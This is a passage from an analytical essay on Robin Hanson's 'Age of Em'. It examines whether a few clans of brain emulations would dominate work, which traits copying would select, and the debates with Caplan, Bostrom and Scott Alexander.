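Nobody has measured the extreme tail of ability in most occupations, and wealth is a poor proxy because it compounds in ways that skill doesn't. A lead of 3 to 10 percent seems a reasonable guess for ordinary work. That is enough to exclude an otherwise identical rival that only breaks even, but most rivals would differ in other ways.

### Training and practice

A large clan can spread the cost of training over more copies. If a lawyer's training costs $1 million a year and her hardware $1,000, as before, a new clan that can place only 1,000 copies spends nearly twice as much per lawyer as a clan with a million. To compete, its lawyers would have to be nearly twice as productive. Training costs could therefore keep out small clans far more effectively than differences in talent do.

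The advantage shrinks as clans grow, however. With 100,000 copies, training costs $10 per lawyer, or 1 percent of the hardware bill, so further growth can save at most that 1 percent. A market for 10 million lawyers could therefore support 100 clans of this size, each with costs less than 1 percent above a monopolist's. Training costs set a minimum clan size for each job, and the job's concentration depends on how large that minimum is relative to the market, so a rare speciality might have room for only one clan and a common one for hundreds.

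A clan can also spend money on finding out which training works. In the chapter summaries of his book, Hanson says employers would want workers to vary little in productivity but trainees to vary a lot. A clan could train 1,000 copies of the same lawyer in different firms and under different teachers, then staff its workforce entirely with copies of the best one. If trainees' results had a standard deviation of 2 percent, the best of 1,000 would be about 6.5 percent better than the average trainee. That is twice the talent gap Hanson calculates between the best and second-best clans, so a well-financed clan with the second-best original could beat a poorer clan with the best one.

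Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans might have a central body decide how many copies to make, so that the clan could charge enough to recover its training costs. Copies might not obey such a body, but without some similar arrangement, a clan might never recover the cost of expensive training.

### Arriving early

The first scans would have more time to practise than later ones. If the first successful emulation ran at a thousand times human speed and the next scan came a month later, the first would already have about eighty years of extra experience. It would also have a record that employers could check. Hanson argued in his 1994 essay that this lead would be larger if uploading arrived later, because computers would be cheaper by then and the first uploads would run faster.

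The first people scanned need not be the most able. In his essay, Hanson notes that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because it might be easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains. They would then have an early lead because they had arranged to be frozen, whatever their ability. Hanson later expected the most productive people to dominate, which would require able latecomers to overtake these early uploads.

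Evidence from consumer products suggests that early entrants often keep an advantage. Kohli and Sah (2006), in *Some Empirical Regularities in Market Shares*, report earlier research on anti-ulcer drugs and certain packaged goods, which found that a brand's market share was inversely proportional to the square root of its order of entry. The fourth brand to arrive had about half the share of the first, and a hundredth would have had a tenth. If 1,000 clans followed the same rule, the first would hold 1.6 percent of the total and the first 100 would hold 30 percent. In his essay, Hanson imagined a much larger advantage, with a few dozen early uploads filling almost every job.

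Early scans also have a disadvantage. In Hanson's book, the first people scanned are at the peak of their careers, while later ones are younger and can still learn more. Minds grow less flexible with experience, so a clan would save backups and train new workers from them, but it could never go back further than the original scan. A clan that began with a fifty-year-old lawyer would have no thirty-year-old version of her to retrain when the legal system changed. Hanson has also argued that the gains from moving first shrank with each great transition, from foraging to farming to industry, partly because people got better at sharing what they had learned.

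A good record protects early clans for longer when talent is harder to find. In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, David Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity of talent comes from a failure to discover it. If nobody has tested thousands of potentially brilliant lawyers, a clan with a proven record can stay ahead of people who are just as good. But with emulation, an employer could run a copy of an unknown candidate through a month of real cases in under an hour of calendar time, and compare the results with the established clan's on the same cases. After the first rush, reputation would therefore probably protect a clan less than it protects a human professional.

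### Dealing with people one knows

Hanson expects emulations to favour types they already know. In his book, the 1,000 most productive clans each go by a single name, such as "John", know each other very well and discriminate against less common clans. He compares this to forager bands, whose members dealt mostly with people they had known all their lives. An emulation that has worked with fifty Johns has a good idea of how another John will handle criticism or working late, but it couldn't learn this about a stranger from a test score.

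Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that familiarity can create stars even without differences in talent, disagreeing with Rosen about the link between talent and success. In Adler's account, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with others, so they benefit from following whoever is already popular. One of several equally gifted singers can then become a star by luck. A similar process could work among clans. Everyone would learn to work with John because everyone else had, and a slightly better worker whom nobody knew would lose the job to him.

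Familiarity explains why each emulation might deal with a few hundred clans, since memory and time limit how many people anyone can know well, but not why those clans would be the same everywhere. Programmers in one city could know one set of clans and doctors in another city a different set, so the world could contain many thousands of successful clans. Familiarity would produce a single worldwide list only if workers moved often between cities and trades, or if clans advertised themselves to everyone.

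### Families, firms and brands

Hanson also argues from the statistics of group sizes. He says that the sizes of families, counted by surname, have a tail exponent of about 2, while those of firms, cities and nations have an exponent of about 1, which means their sizes are more unequal. His explanation is that people who share a surname succeed or fail mostly on their own, while a firm's departments share its fortunes. When luck affects a whole group at once, some groups become very large. Emulations in a clan would share a reputation and many of the same abilities, so Hanson expects clan sizes to be at least as unequal as those of firms, and perhaps as unequal as those of brands competing in the same market.

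Hanson uses Kohli and Sah's data on 1,171 brands in 91 categories of food and sporting goods. He reports a tail exponent below 1 in 83 percent of the categories with a statistically significant estimate. He predicts that a few clans would dominate each occupation, as a few brands dominate each kind of product, though probably no clan would have more than a third of the total.

If clan sizes follow a power law exactly, the size of the r-th largest clan is proportional to r^(−1/k), where k is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1, the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, and the tenth-largest is one-tenth the size of the largest.

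| Tail exponent | Largest clan | Top 10 clans | Top 100 clans | Clans that make up half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 8% | 30% | about 260 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 69% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 94% | 99% | 1 |

All these economies have 1,000 clans, but "a few clans dominate" would poorly describe the economy in the top row and understate the concentration in the bottom one. An exponent of 0.5 across the whole economy would also break Hanson's ceiling of a third for the largest clan. With 1,000 clans, the largest reaches that ceiling when the exponent is about 0.72, so the ceiling allows only part of the range he takes from brands.

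In *Future Wealth Inequity*, Hanson adds that the largest firms, cities and fortunes should make up smaller fractions of their totals as population grows. This holds when the exponent is 1, where the largest clan's share would fall from 13 percent with 1,000 clans to 7 percent with a million. But when the exponent is 0.5, the largest clan's share stays at 61 percent however many small clans are added.

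### A problem with the surname figure

Hanson's contrast between families and firms seems to come from mixing two ways of measuring. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains that researchers can describe the same power law by counting how many groups have a given size or how many have at least that size. The first count gives an exponent one higher than the second, which is called the tail exponent. Newman's estimate for American surnames is 1.94 by the first method, so the tail exponent is 0.94. Zanette and Manrubia, in *Vertical transmission of culture and the distribution of family names*, also use the first method and find an exponent close to 2 for surnames in the United States and Berlin. Hanson's figure of 1 for firms is a tail exponent, so surnames are about as unequal as firms when both are measured the same way.

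According to Newman, about three quarters of Americans have one of the 15,000 most common surnames, roughly 1 percent of all surnames in the country. He also warns that surnames may not follow a single power law across their whole range. Still, a few surnames became very common without the people who share them needing to act together. This removes most of the historical trend that Hanson hoped to extend, from loosely connected families to tightly connected firms and then to clans.

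Zanette and Manrubia's model shows how this can happen by chance. It starts with a small population and adds one person at a time. Each newcomer gets a new surname with probability α and otherwise takes the surname of a randomly chosen person, so a name with twice as many bearers is twice as likely to gain another. No surname is better than any other, but those that get an early lead tend to keep it. After a long time the tail exponent approaches 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half of newcomers get new names and close to 1 if new names are rare. Adding random deaths makes little difference when α is small.

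The same model could describe clans if each newcomer with a new name is a fresh scan and every other newcomer is a copy of a randomly chosen emulation. In a population of a trillion emulations, fresh scans would make up less than 1 percent even if all 8 billion living humans had been scanned, so the tail exponent would be about 1.01. Random copying alone would then produce roughly the middle row of the table, so large clans would be weak evidence that their originals were the best workers. If employers chose whom to copy by ability, clan sizes would probably be even more unequal.

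How concentrated copies are among a few originals also depends on whether new scans keep pace with copying. *Family name distributions* (2008) compares countries where new surnames appear in proportion to the population with Korea, where the number of names has grown slowly and steadily. In the first group, the number of people per name follows a power law much like the American one. In Korea, that number falls by roughly the same percentage with each step down the ranking, so a short list of names covers most people. *Korean Family Name Distribution in the Past* (2008) uses the genealogies of ten families, which include the birth years and surnames of women who married into them, and finds that this pattern held for 500 years.

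An emulation economy would probably look more like Korea, because emulations could multiply without limit while the supply of humans to scan stayed nearly fixed. Hanson's era lasts only a year or two of calendar time, so a baby born at its start would be a toddler at its end. If each clan were 10 percent smaller than the one above it, the largest would hold 10 percent of the population and the top 22 would hold 90 percent. This is perhaps a better statistical argument for a few clans than Hanson's own, since it doesn't depend on clans being organised or originals being superior.

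### How much clans resemble brands

The brand figures need care too. Kohli and Sah fit the formula

s = A(a + r)^(−b)

where s is a brand's market share, r is its rank, and A, a and b are constants that differ between products. The tail exponent is 1/b, so a value of b above 1 gives an exponent below 1. But the constant a changes the shares at the top. In one food category with 20 brands, b is 2.03 and a is 4.78. The tail exponent is therefore about 0.5, and a pure power law would give the leading brand about 64 percent of the market. With the constant included, the leader gets about 20 percent. If 1,000 clans followed this second curve, the largest would hold about 16 percent and the top 100 about 96 percent. A job could then have an exponent as low as Hanson suggests and still respect his ceiling of a third.

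The estimates also rest on few brands. Each food category has between 4 and 27, because the data leave out any brand with less than 1 percent of its market. In 17 of the 48 food categories, b reached the upper limit of 10 that Kohli and Sah set. For most of those 17, an exponential curve like the Korean one fits about as well as a power law. The data support the claim that a handful of brands usually lead each market, but they are a weak basis for a precise exponent and a weaker one for applying it to a thousand competitors.

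The most relevant similarity between clans and brands is that both can supply a predictable product in whatever quantity buyers want. An employer who has worked with one John could order a thousand more with similar confidence, much as a buyer who has tried one box of a cereal knows what the next will be like. Clans might be even more concentrated than brands, for two reasons. First, a clan can't acquire another original's gift for mathematics the way a cereal maker can imitate a rival's recipe. Second, a lower-quality cereal can survive by being cheap, but an emulation already earning little more than its hardware costs has almost no room to cut its price.

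Other differences make the comparison less useful. Kohli and Sah describe a pattern without explaining its cause, and some of the likely causes have little to do with quality. *Category–level drivers of the market share–rank power law relationship* (2024) studied 790 categories of packaged goods and found that brands had more equal shares where the product was important to retailers, where stores ran many promotions and where customers bought in large volumes. Emulations wouldn't be sold in supermarkets, and employers can test a worker much more thoroughly than shoppers test a cereal, so familiarity should count for less. The analogy makes it plausible that a few clans would lead a typical occupation, but we can't use it to work out whether the whole economy would have a few hundred important clans or fifty thousand.

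### Leading one occupation or all of them

Clans can have almost equal shares of all jobs even if every occupation has a dominant clan. Suppose there are 1,000 clans and 1,000 occupations of equal size, and clan sizes within each occupation have a tail exponent of 0.5, so the leading clan has 61 percent of the jobs. If every clan ranks first in one occupation, second in another, and so on down to last, each holds exactly 0.1 percent of all jobs. If one clan instead ranked first in every occupation, it would hold 61 percent of all jobs.

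A clan could also become very large by being the best at a common job, because occupations differ in size. If their sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1, the largest occupation would contain 13 percent of all jobs. A clan that led only that occupation would have 61 percent of those jobs, or about 8 percent of the economy, while the leader of the smallest occupation would have a tiny share.

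Hanson notes this difference when he discusses firms. Firm sizes are more unequal within a product category than across the whole economy, and he infers that firms do badly when they try to manage too many kinds of product. In *The size-rank relationship for market shares of consumer packaged goods*, Bae, Gruca and colleagues (2020) compared broad categories with their narrower subcategories. Market shares were more equal in the broad categories, as one would expect if the leader of one subcategory often doesn't lead another.

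How many clans dominate the economy depends on how much one person's advantages carry over between jobs. Great violinists are rarely great structural engineers, but diligence and quick learning help almost everywhere. If those general qualities mattered most, the same few clans would fill the top places in many trades. Hanson's thousand clans are an intermediate case, in which each clan would lead or nearly lead a few occupations and most would be minor or absent in the rest. This seems more likely than one clan leading every trade, because being the best at a trade takes an unusual combination of talents in addition to the general ones. However, the best clan in any trade may lead by only a few percent, so training could let one versatile clan spread across many related trades.

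### What would keep other clans in work

Jobs with the same title differ, and this is the simplest obstacle to dominance. Suppose the best clan of lawyers is 3 percent more productive on average than the second, but each clan's performance varies across types of contract with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The second clan would then be better at about 24 percent of contract types. If the standard deviation were 10 percent, it would be better at about 42 percent. Many other clans would also excel at some contracts. Modest variation between jobs could therefore protect a fairly large number of clans from a rival with a small average lead. It would protect them much less if ability had a fat tail, because the best clan's lead would then tend to be larger.

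Employers in creative trades might also want workers who think differently from one another, which counts against large clans there. But in fields such as contract law, Hanson expected standardised workers to have an advantage, because a uniform reputation helps. He added that copies might try hard to differ from one another, as he believed identical twins do when raised together. Copies of one person would still share many blind spots.

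Averaging forecasts illustrates how much accuracy could be lost by relying on copies of a few people. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.8 between copies of the same person and 0.2 between different people. The average forecast of a million copies of one person still has an error of about 0.89. Averaging ten forecasters from ten different clans reduces the error to 0.53. Averaging one forecaster from each of 100 clans reduces it only to 0.46, and adding more clans can't bring it below about 0.45.

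Most of the benefit of variety comes from the first ten or so clans. In Hanson's book, work teams mix people with different information and styles of thinking, and large labour markets create the same team many times over. An economy could copy one well-chosen team of ten a billion times, and every employer would have a varied team even if the world had only ten clans. The value of diverse thinking makes a single clan unlikely to take over, but it is a much weaker reason to expect thousands of clans. Research might be an exception, because a billion identical teams would tend to miss the same discoveries.

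New scans would often displace the leading clans in the early months, but rarely after that. If 1,000 people drawn at random have already been scanned, the next has a one in 1,001 chance of being better than all of them at a particular job. Across 1,000 occupations that need unrelated talents, that person would be the best at about one on average. After a million scans, only about one newcomer in a thousand would be the best at any of them. Leaders would change less often early on if the first clans had already made it too expensive to train a challenger.

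Clans would have to compete again for some jobs as the work changed. Hanson expects the economy to change so fast that emulations running at less than a thousand times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended. A clan that dominated one kind of engineering might have no special gift for the kind that replaced it. But its money, known learning ability and backup from before it specialised would help it enter the new field. Other clans would replace some of the leaders, but the new leading clans need not be any smaller than the old ones.

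Fear of depending on one clan might set a firmer limit on concentration. If one clan did all the accounting, every accountant in the world could fall for the same fraud, and a dispute with that clan could stop every payroll. An employer can reduce this risk by giving some work to a rival clan. If the rival is 3 percent worse, moving a fifth of the work to it reduces output by about 0.6 percent. If the best clan is 26 percent better than the rival, the loss is about 4 percent. Where talent gaps are small, employers could therefore keep several clans in business with little loss, which gives some support to Hanson's ceiling of a third. But each employer would protect only itself, and a firm that divided its accounts between two clans could still fail because its bank, its insurer and all its customers had relied on one of them.

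## Which traits and values copying would select

An employer who divides the accounts between two clans still has to choose which two, and talent is only one consideration. The best accountant alive might refuse to have her brain scanned, or might ask for so much pay that a less talented rival does the same work for less. Employers would then use many copies of the rival instead.

### What makes a mind copyable

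Copyability means the abilities, preferences and circumstances that lead to many copies of a mind. It includes productivity, a low reservation wage and willingness to be copied. The last two differ, since someone might work for very little herself and still hate the idea of a million others with her memories. Spur work also requires minds that accept ending after an hour or two, and lenders need minds that repay. The original must be scanned before other clans have trained for the job. In 1994, Hanson advised readers who hoped to become highly copied uploads to ask whether they could get along with people like themselves.

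Very few people would rank high on every trait. If the six main traits were unrelated, one person in a million would be in the top tenth for all six. About 8,000 such people would be alive today, but the first 1,000 scans would probably include none of them, so early employers would have to accept weakness in one trait to get strength in another.

Suppose a copy's hardware, energy and support cost $1,000 a year. Ana does $1,300 worth of work a year but won't agree to be copied unless the copy is paid at least $1,250. Ben does $1,150 worth of work but agrees to $1,020. An investor who funds a copy would keep $50 a year from Ana's work and $130 from Ben's, so investors make more copies of Ben even though his work is worth less. But if one in ten copies of Ben vanishes with the year's earnings, the average profit per copy falls to $15, and investors do better by copying Ana.

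Some of these traits conflict. A lender's last resort is to evict a defaulting copy from its hardware, but a copy that accepts its own end has little reason to fear this. Hanson's essay suggests lending to a whole family of copies, or refusing credit to anyone whose copy has defaulted on purpose. These deter only borrowers who care what happens to their other copies. Lenders would therefore want people who accept their own end but still worry about their clan's credit, which is an unusual combination.

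The people scanned first may be reluctant to work for low pay. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes them as volunteers with high incomes. They would be productive, but they would be used to comfort and would give up the most by volunteering. Someone near death would give up much less, but may be past her most productive years.

### How copying would revive natural selection

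Hanson relies on selection to push pay below the $5,000 that the contract lawyer in the earlier example asked for. If an equally good lawyer who asks for only $1,600 is scanned, her copies take the work, and nobody pays for more copies of the first lawyer. The typical lawyer then wants much less, even though neither woman has changed her mind.

Hanson sees this as the return of a process that has nearly stalled in humans. In Darwinian theory, if children inherit values, a species should end up with values that produce the largest population its technology can support. By "values" he means all preferences, desires and moral convictions. On this view, Europe's falling population is a temporary result of rapid change, and groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century, might one day predominate. But human generations are long, the economy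 changes faster than birth rates can respond, and children also pick up ideas from people other than their parents.

Copying removes these obstacles. A copy starts with all the values of the original mind, so outside ideas have less influence on them. It needs no childhood, and the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and lenders supply money. Selection would also be severe, because falling pay would leave only capable people who "value life even when life is hard".

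Natural selection takes effect only as the unfit fail, but lenders could speed up the process by interviewing candidates and turning most of them down. Hanson expects investors to look for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since those people would be the most likely to repay.

Because money buys copies directly, Hanson expects selection to favour emulations whose values lead them to earn the highest long-run financial return on everything their lineage invests in, including new copies, new skills and leisure. He doesn't expect it to make emulations as poor as possible, or to favour those most eager to copy themselves. Selection would keep leisure that pays for itself and remove "frills" that don't. People too reluctant to copy themselves would become rarer. People who make copies because they like having them would too, but only after a period in which they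 were more numerous. Raising a child would rarely be a good investment, so selection would also work against the wish for children, but Hanson thinks this might be the hardest value to change because it is so deeply ingrained.

An invented example shows how long eager copiers might remain more numerous than a clan that copies less. Two clans start with $1 million each. The first puts half its money into copies and half into training and tools, and its wealth doubles every month. The second puts everything into copies, who are less well equipped, so its wealth grows by only 90 percent a month. The second clan starts with twice as many members, and the first takes about thirteen and a half months to outnumber it. That is more than half of Hanson's era, even if the era lasts two years.

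### The result Hanson builds on

Hanson cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990) for the claim that selection leads to the largest population the environment can sustain. The paper models a steadily growing economy whose population adjusts to its resources. In equilibrium, the population reaches that size, and everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness. People behave as if they were maximising the total well-being of the average person in each generation, without giving later generations less weight.

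This makes them follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain. A generation that saves too little leaves its descendants short of tools and buildings, while one that saves too much leaves them spending most of their effort on upkeep. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out that savings in rich Western countries are well below this rate, so if the model is right about where selection leads, humans have not reached that point.

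Hansson and Stuart describe an end point for populations that reproduce over many generations, so their result can't show how quickly emulations would reach one. They also measure success by counting descendants, whereas Hanson expects selection to favour wealth that can buy descendants. The two measures are roughly equivalent only if a lineage eventually spends its wealth on copies.

Copying should favour more patience than sexual reproduction does. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson wrote that sexual reproduction should on average lead people to discount the future by a factor of two per generation, presumably because a child carries half of each parent's genes. A copy carries everything, so this reason for discounting would not apply. He also cited work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who found that asexual selection favours investors with minimal impatience, accurate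 beliefs and a preference for the logarithm of wealth.

The logarithm matters because a lineage that keeps staking its whole fortune will eventually be ruined. Suppose a bet triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances. Staking the whole fortune each time gives an average gain of 50 percent a round, but a single loss ends the lineage. Staking half gives no long-run growth, since each win doubles the fortune and each loss halves it. Staking a quarter gives long-run growth of about 6 percent a round, the most any fixed fraction can give, and is what someone maximising the average logarithm of wealth would choose.

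A clan can take much bigger risks with its individual members. If 1,000 copies cost $1,000 each, and each has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000, the clan spends $1 million and can expect about $2 million back, even though about 900 copies fail and lose their hardware. In his essay, Hanson predicts that selection would favour people who regard such a failure as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Successful clans would still be careful with their overall wealth.

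### How fast selection could work

The replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe competition between types, gives a way to test the speed of selection:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is clan i's share of all emulations, f_i is the clan's growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all clans, weighted by their shares. A clan's share rises if the clan grows faster than average. When we compare two clans, the average cancels out, and the ratio of their sizes changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates:

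x_1(t)/x_2(t) = [x_1(0)/x_2(0)] × e^((f_1 − f_2)t)

On Hanson's working figures, a two-year era has 24 monthly doublings. If an ordinary clan doubles each month and a favoured clan multiplies by 2(1 + s), where s is its edge, the favoured clan gains on the ordinary one by a factor of (1 + s)^24 over the era. For a thousandfold gain, s must be 1000^(1/24) − 1, or about 0.33, which means the favoured clan must grow to about 2.67 times its size every month.

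| Edge per doubling | Gain on a rival after 24 doublings | Doublings needed for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | 694 |
| 3% | 2 times | 234 |
| 10% | 10 times | 72 |
| 33% | about 1,000 times | 24 |
| 100% | 17 million times | 10 |

The best worker leads the second-best by about 3 percent. If that lead made the best worker's clan grow 3 percent more each time the economy doubled, the clan would only double in size relative to its rival over the entire era. Small growth advantages therefore act too slowly to produce dominance. Running minds faster doesn't by itself add doublings, because their number depends on how fast factories can build.

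A clan could come to dominate quickly only through choices about whom to copy. If one clan gets every new job while existing emulations keep theirs, the combined share of all the other clans halves each month as the population doubles, and falls below 0.1 percent after ten months. Selection would also act quickly against people who refuse to be copied at all, because their clans don't grow. Selection for slightly more patience or slightly better judgement about risk would take much longer.

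Employers could act even faster by replacing short-lived copies. At a thousand times human speed, a spur that works for eight hours lasts about 29 seconds of calendar time. An employer who finds a better plumber can start copies of him as soon as the current batch finishes, so the whole workforce could change in half a minute. Even slight preferences would add up. If one clan gained 0.1 percent on another at each replacement, its size relative to the other would grow a thousandfold in a little over two days.

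Selection through copying would be closer to hiring than to natural selection. The traits that spread would be those that employers and lenders noticed and wanted, which might differ from those that give a lineage the highest return in the long run. Investors with poor judgement would lose money and influence, but this would take time. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger on which minds would be common early in the era than on which values would eventually prevail.

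### What exact copying leaves to choose from

Selection also needs differences to act on, and exact copying creates none. Human parents produce new combinations of traits in every child, but an operator who copies an emulation can check repeatedly that the copy is identical before running it, so there would be almost no random errors. If the lowest amount that any capable lawyer among those scanned asks for is $1,600, copying can make that lawyer the typical one, but it can't produce one who asks for $1,400.

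Hanson accepted this limit in his essay. He expected the values of the few most extreme early uploads to dominate soon. Further change would then depend on how far people's values drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. The starting group therefore matters a great deal. If a trait follows a bell curve, as Hanson assumes for ability, the most extreme of the first 1,000 people scanned would already be about half as far from the average as the most extreme person alive.

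Copies of one person would drift apart as they worked in different jobs, which would supply some new variation. Hanson thought their efforts to differ from one another might extend to their values. A clan could then save and copy whichever version turned out best, but that mind would be older and less flexible, with a shorter career ahead, which would limit how far values could change this way. Clans that train new workers from early backups would also discard most of the drift each time they started again.

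Deliberate changes to minds could go further. In his book, Hanson suggests that many of the most productive emulations might accept a tweak that suppresses sexual desire. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, expects much larger changes, because experimenters could try a change on thousands of identical copies, compare them with unchanged ones and reload any that came to harm. He imagines stimulants that act only on chosen parts of the brain, without the physical side effects of a drug, and switches that control a worker's sense of reward. If such tweaks worked, employers would no longer need to find a person who already had the traits they wanted.

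### Would employers choose the docile?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes typical emulations as smart, hard-working, married and religious, based on the traits associated with success at work today. Caplan asked at Econlib why employers wouldn't instead copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He thinks it is silly to discuss the love lives and religion of such emulations. In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that the whole analysis depends on which people employers copy, and that no standard academic theory answers that question. He wrote that if his own answer is right, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong.

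Caplan (2016) argues that the law wouldn't protect emulations because most humans wouldn't regard them as human. Humans would at first control whose brains to copy and what the copies woke up to, and self-interest would lead them towards slavery. He thinks the main selfish reason for treating slaves well is that owners don't know how much each one can do. With emulations, an owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and demand the same performance from every other copy. Docile people would be the most profitable to copy because owners wouldn't have to spend anything on frightening them. Caplan compares this to slave owners sending rebellious slaves to "breakers" (Econlib 2016).

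In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson first replies that people can be much more submissive and hard-working than today's workers and still be recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Modern employees accept being ranked far more openly at work than most foragers or farmers would have. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive now, who are not much like robots.

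In his review of research on slavery, Hanson found docility grouped with submissiveness and dependence under the label "passivity". Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, and passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new experience. Of these tendencies, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs, while neuroticism suggests lower productivity.

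This evidence is weaker than it looks because it describes average people. Employers with billions of candidates could still find someone docile, calm and very able, despite a weak link between docility and neuroticism. A better objection is that each extra requirement leaves fewer candidates.

Hanson's figures for the spread of ability allow a rough estimate of how much productivity employers would lose by selecting for docility. Suppose docility is unrelated to ability, and employers consider only the most docile tenth of the world's 8 billion people. The best worker in that pool would be about 8 percent less productive than the best in the world. If they considered only the most docile hundredth, the loss would be about 16 percent. An owner who pays a slave nothing beyond running costs saves whatever a free worker would earn above subsistence, perhaps 10 percent, plus some of the cost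 of supervision. A mild preference for docility could therefore easily save more than it lost, while an extreme one would do so only if supervision were expensive. Employers would probably choose people somewhat more obedient than today's top professionals but far from robotic.

Supervision might be difficult, however. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a human owner who checked on ordinary emulated workers once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years at a time, much like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Managers running faster could work for millennia between checks. McCluskey therefore doubted that owners would have good information about performance. A manager alone for a thousand years would also need judgement and initiative. The lack of supervision could be a reason to want obedient workers too, but obedience is of little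 use when nobody is there to give orders.

Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the original brains, so people would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. This gives emulations limited protection, because the mistreated ones could all be copies of a single capable person who misjudged the risk or whose file someone stole. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved emulation could fill every slave's job. He thinks the outcome would depend mainly on which jobs slaves do better, and expects those to be few because most jobs would be complex.

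Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* recounts how he challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book to see how much of it depends on this dispute. Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims wrong. Hanson counted 63 percent from Caplan's notes, and attributed half of those to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like. Five pages are a small sample, but the disagreement mostly concerns the book's account of social life. Wages would still drop, and a few clans could do most of the work, whether the copied people were docile or ambitious.

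### Could competition remove what people value?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a more drastic kind of selection, in which competition might eliminate everything that makes life worthwhile while technology and wealth kept advancing. He argues that past progress gives no good reason to be confident this won't happen, though he doesn't claim that it will.

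In his first scenario, engineers learn to split uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload rents a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally pays an executive module to run its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually, the economy may be rich and complex but contain no conscious beings to benefit from it. In his second scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dreary work, because play, art, friendship and love no longer help anyone compete.

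Bostrom considers the objection that animals and humans have always done apparently useless things. The peacock's tail and expensive parties may persist because they are hard-to-fake signs of health or wealth. But much of this display serves sexual selection, which uploads wouldn't need, and an upload could prove its qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect its mind directly. Some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth keeping anyway.

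He also thinks that trying to prevent the dangerous types from arising wouldn't work. Perfect copying stops random mutation, but some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to compete better. He proposes changing which types succeed, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. He thinks only a singleton, a single decision-making body that can govern the world and prevent challenges to its rule, could sustain such a policy, because any smaller power that tried it would fall behind its rivals.

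The first scenario falls outside the era Hanson describes. He treats emulations as whole minds that nobody can take apart, and he wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once people could merge minds or split off parts of them. Bostrom allows that roughly human-sized minds might be the most efficient even then, if a language module and a mathematics module work well only when engineers have fitted them to each other.

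People who enjoy life might survive even if they were outcompeted. If the law protected their property, they could keep their numbers steady while becoming a smaller share of a much larger population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their competitors would take resources that happier minds could have used. But he also grants that joyless or unconscious workers might create more wealth than they took, leaving everyone else richer. Whether these workers do harm therefore depends partly on who owns what they produce.

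Alexander's worry is close to Bostrom's second scenario, and he thinks it could come true within Hanson's era. He pictures a range of possible worlds, from the present one to an economy in which machines trade with each other for no human purpose. A world of emulations with leisure is partway along that range, and a world of emulations without leisure is closer to the machine economy. He expects that the right tweaks would produce workers who can think only about their current task.

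In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that much of what looks like waste helps people work. Breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build good relationships, which love and sex can help maintain. Hanson points out that Alexander holds a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, and doubts that drugs to sharpen his focus would make Alexander more productive overall.

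This is a good reason to expect the copied people to keep normal human personalities, at least at first, but a weaker reason to expect them to have much leisure. A spur that lasts two hours doesn't need to rest, make friends or keep its marriage going. One version of the plumber could take the holiday, and a thousand copies could start work remembering it. Each would have a full human character and the benefits of a good rest, but the clan would spend almost all its subjective time working.

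Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day, but he objects anyway. He compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people also have plenty of food and full employment. Hanson answers that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to value emulations like them. We probably can, but the workers' contentment would be little evidence that their conditions were good, because employers would have picked them for being content with those conditions.

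## Whether copies in a clan would act as one

Employers who copied a contented accountant a million times would get a million people with the same temperament, but the copies wouldn't necessarily act together. This matters for Hanson's claim about dominance. A clan that supplies a tenth of the world's accountants can hold out for higher pay, buy a bank or swing an election only if its members cooperate rather than compete with one another.

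### What copies share, and for how long

At the moment of copying, two emulations have the same memories, skills, habits, secrets and preferences. Selfish copies can become rivals for anything that can't be copied. If Ana wants to keep her flat and her husband, both copies of Ana want the same flat and husband. Identical patriots have less to fight over, because they want things for their country rather than for themselves.

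Copies would then diverge as they had different experiences. Fast copies could live decades apart within a calendar month, with different colleagues, marriages and grudges. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about biological clones, predicts that members of a clone clan would be alike in intelligence and personality but disagree a good deal about politics, since people inherit political views only weakly. Emulations would start out more alike, because a copy begins with all of the original's opinions, but they would have plenty of time to change their minds.

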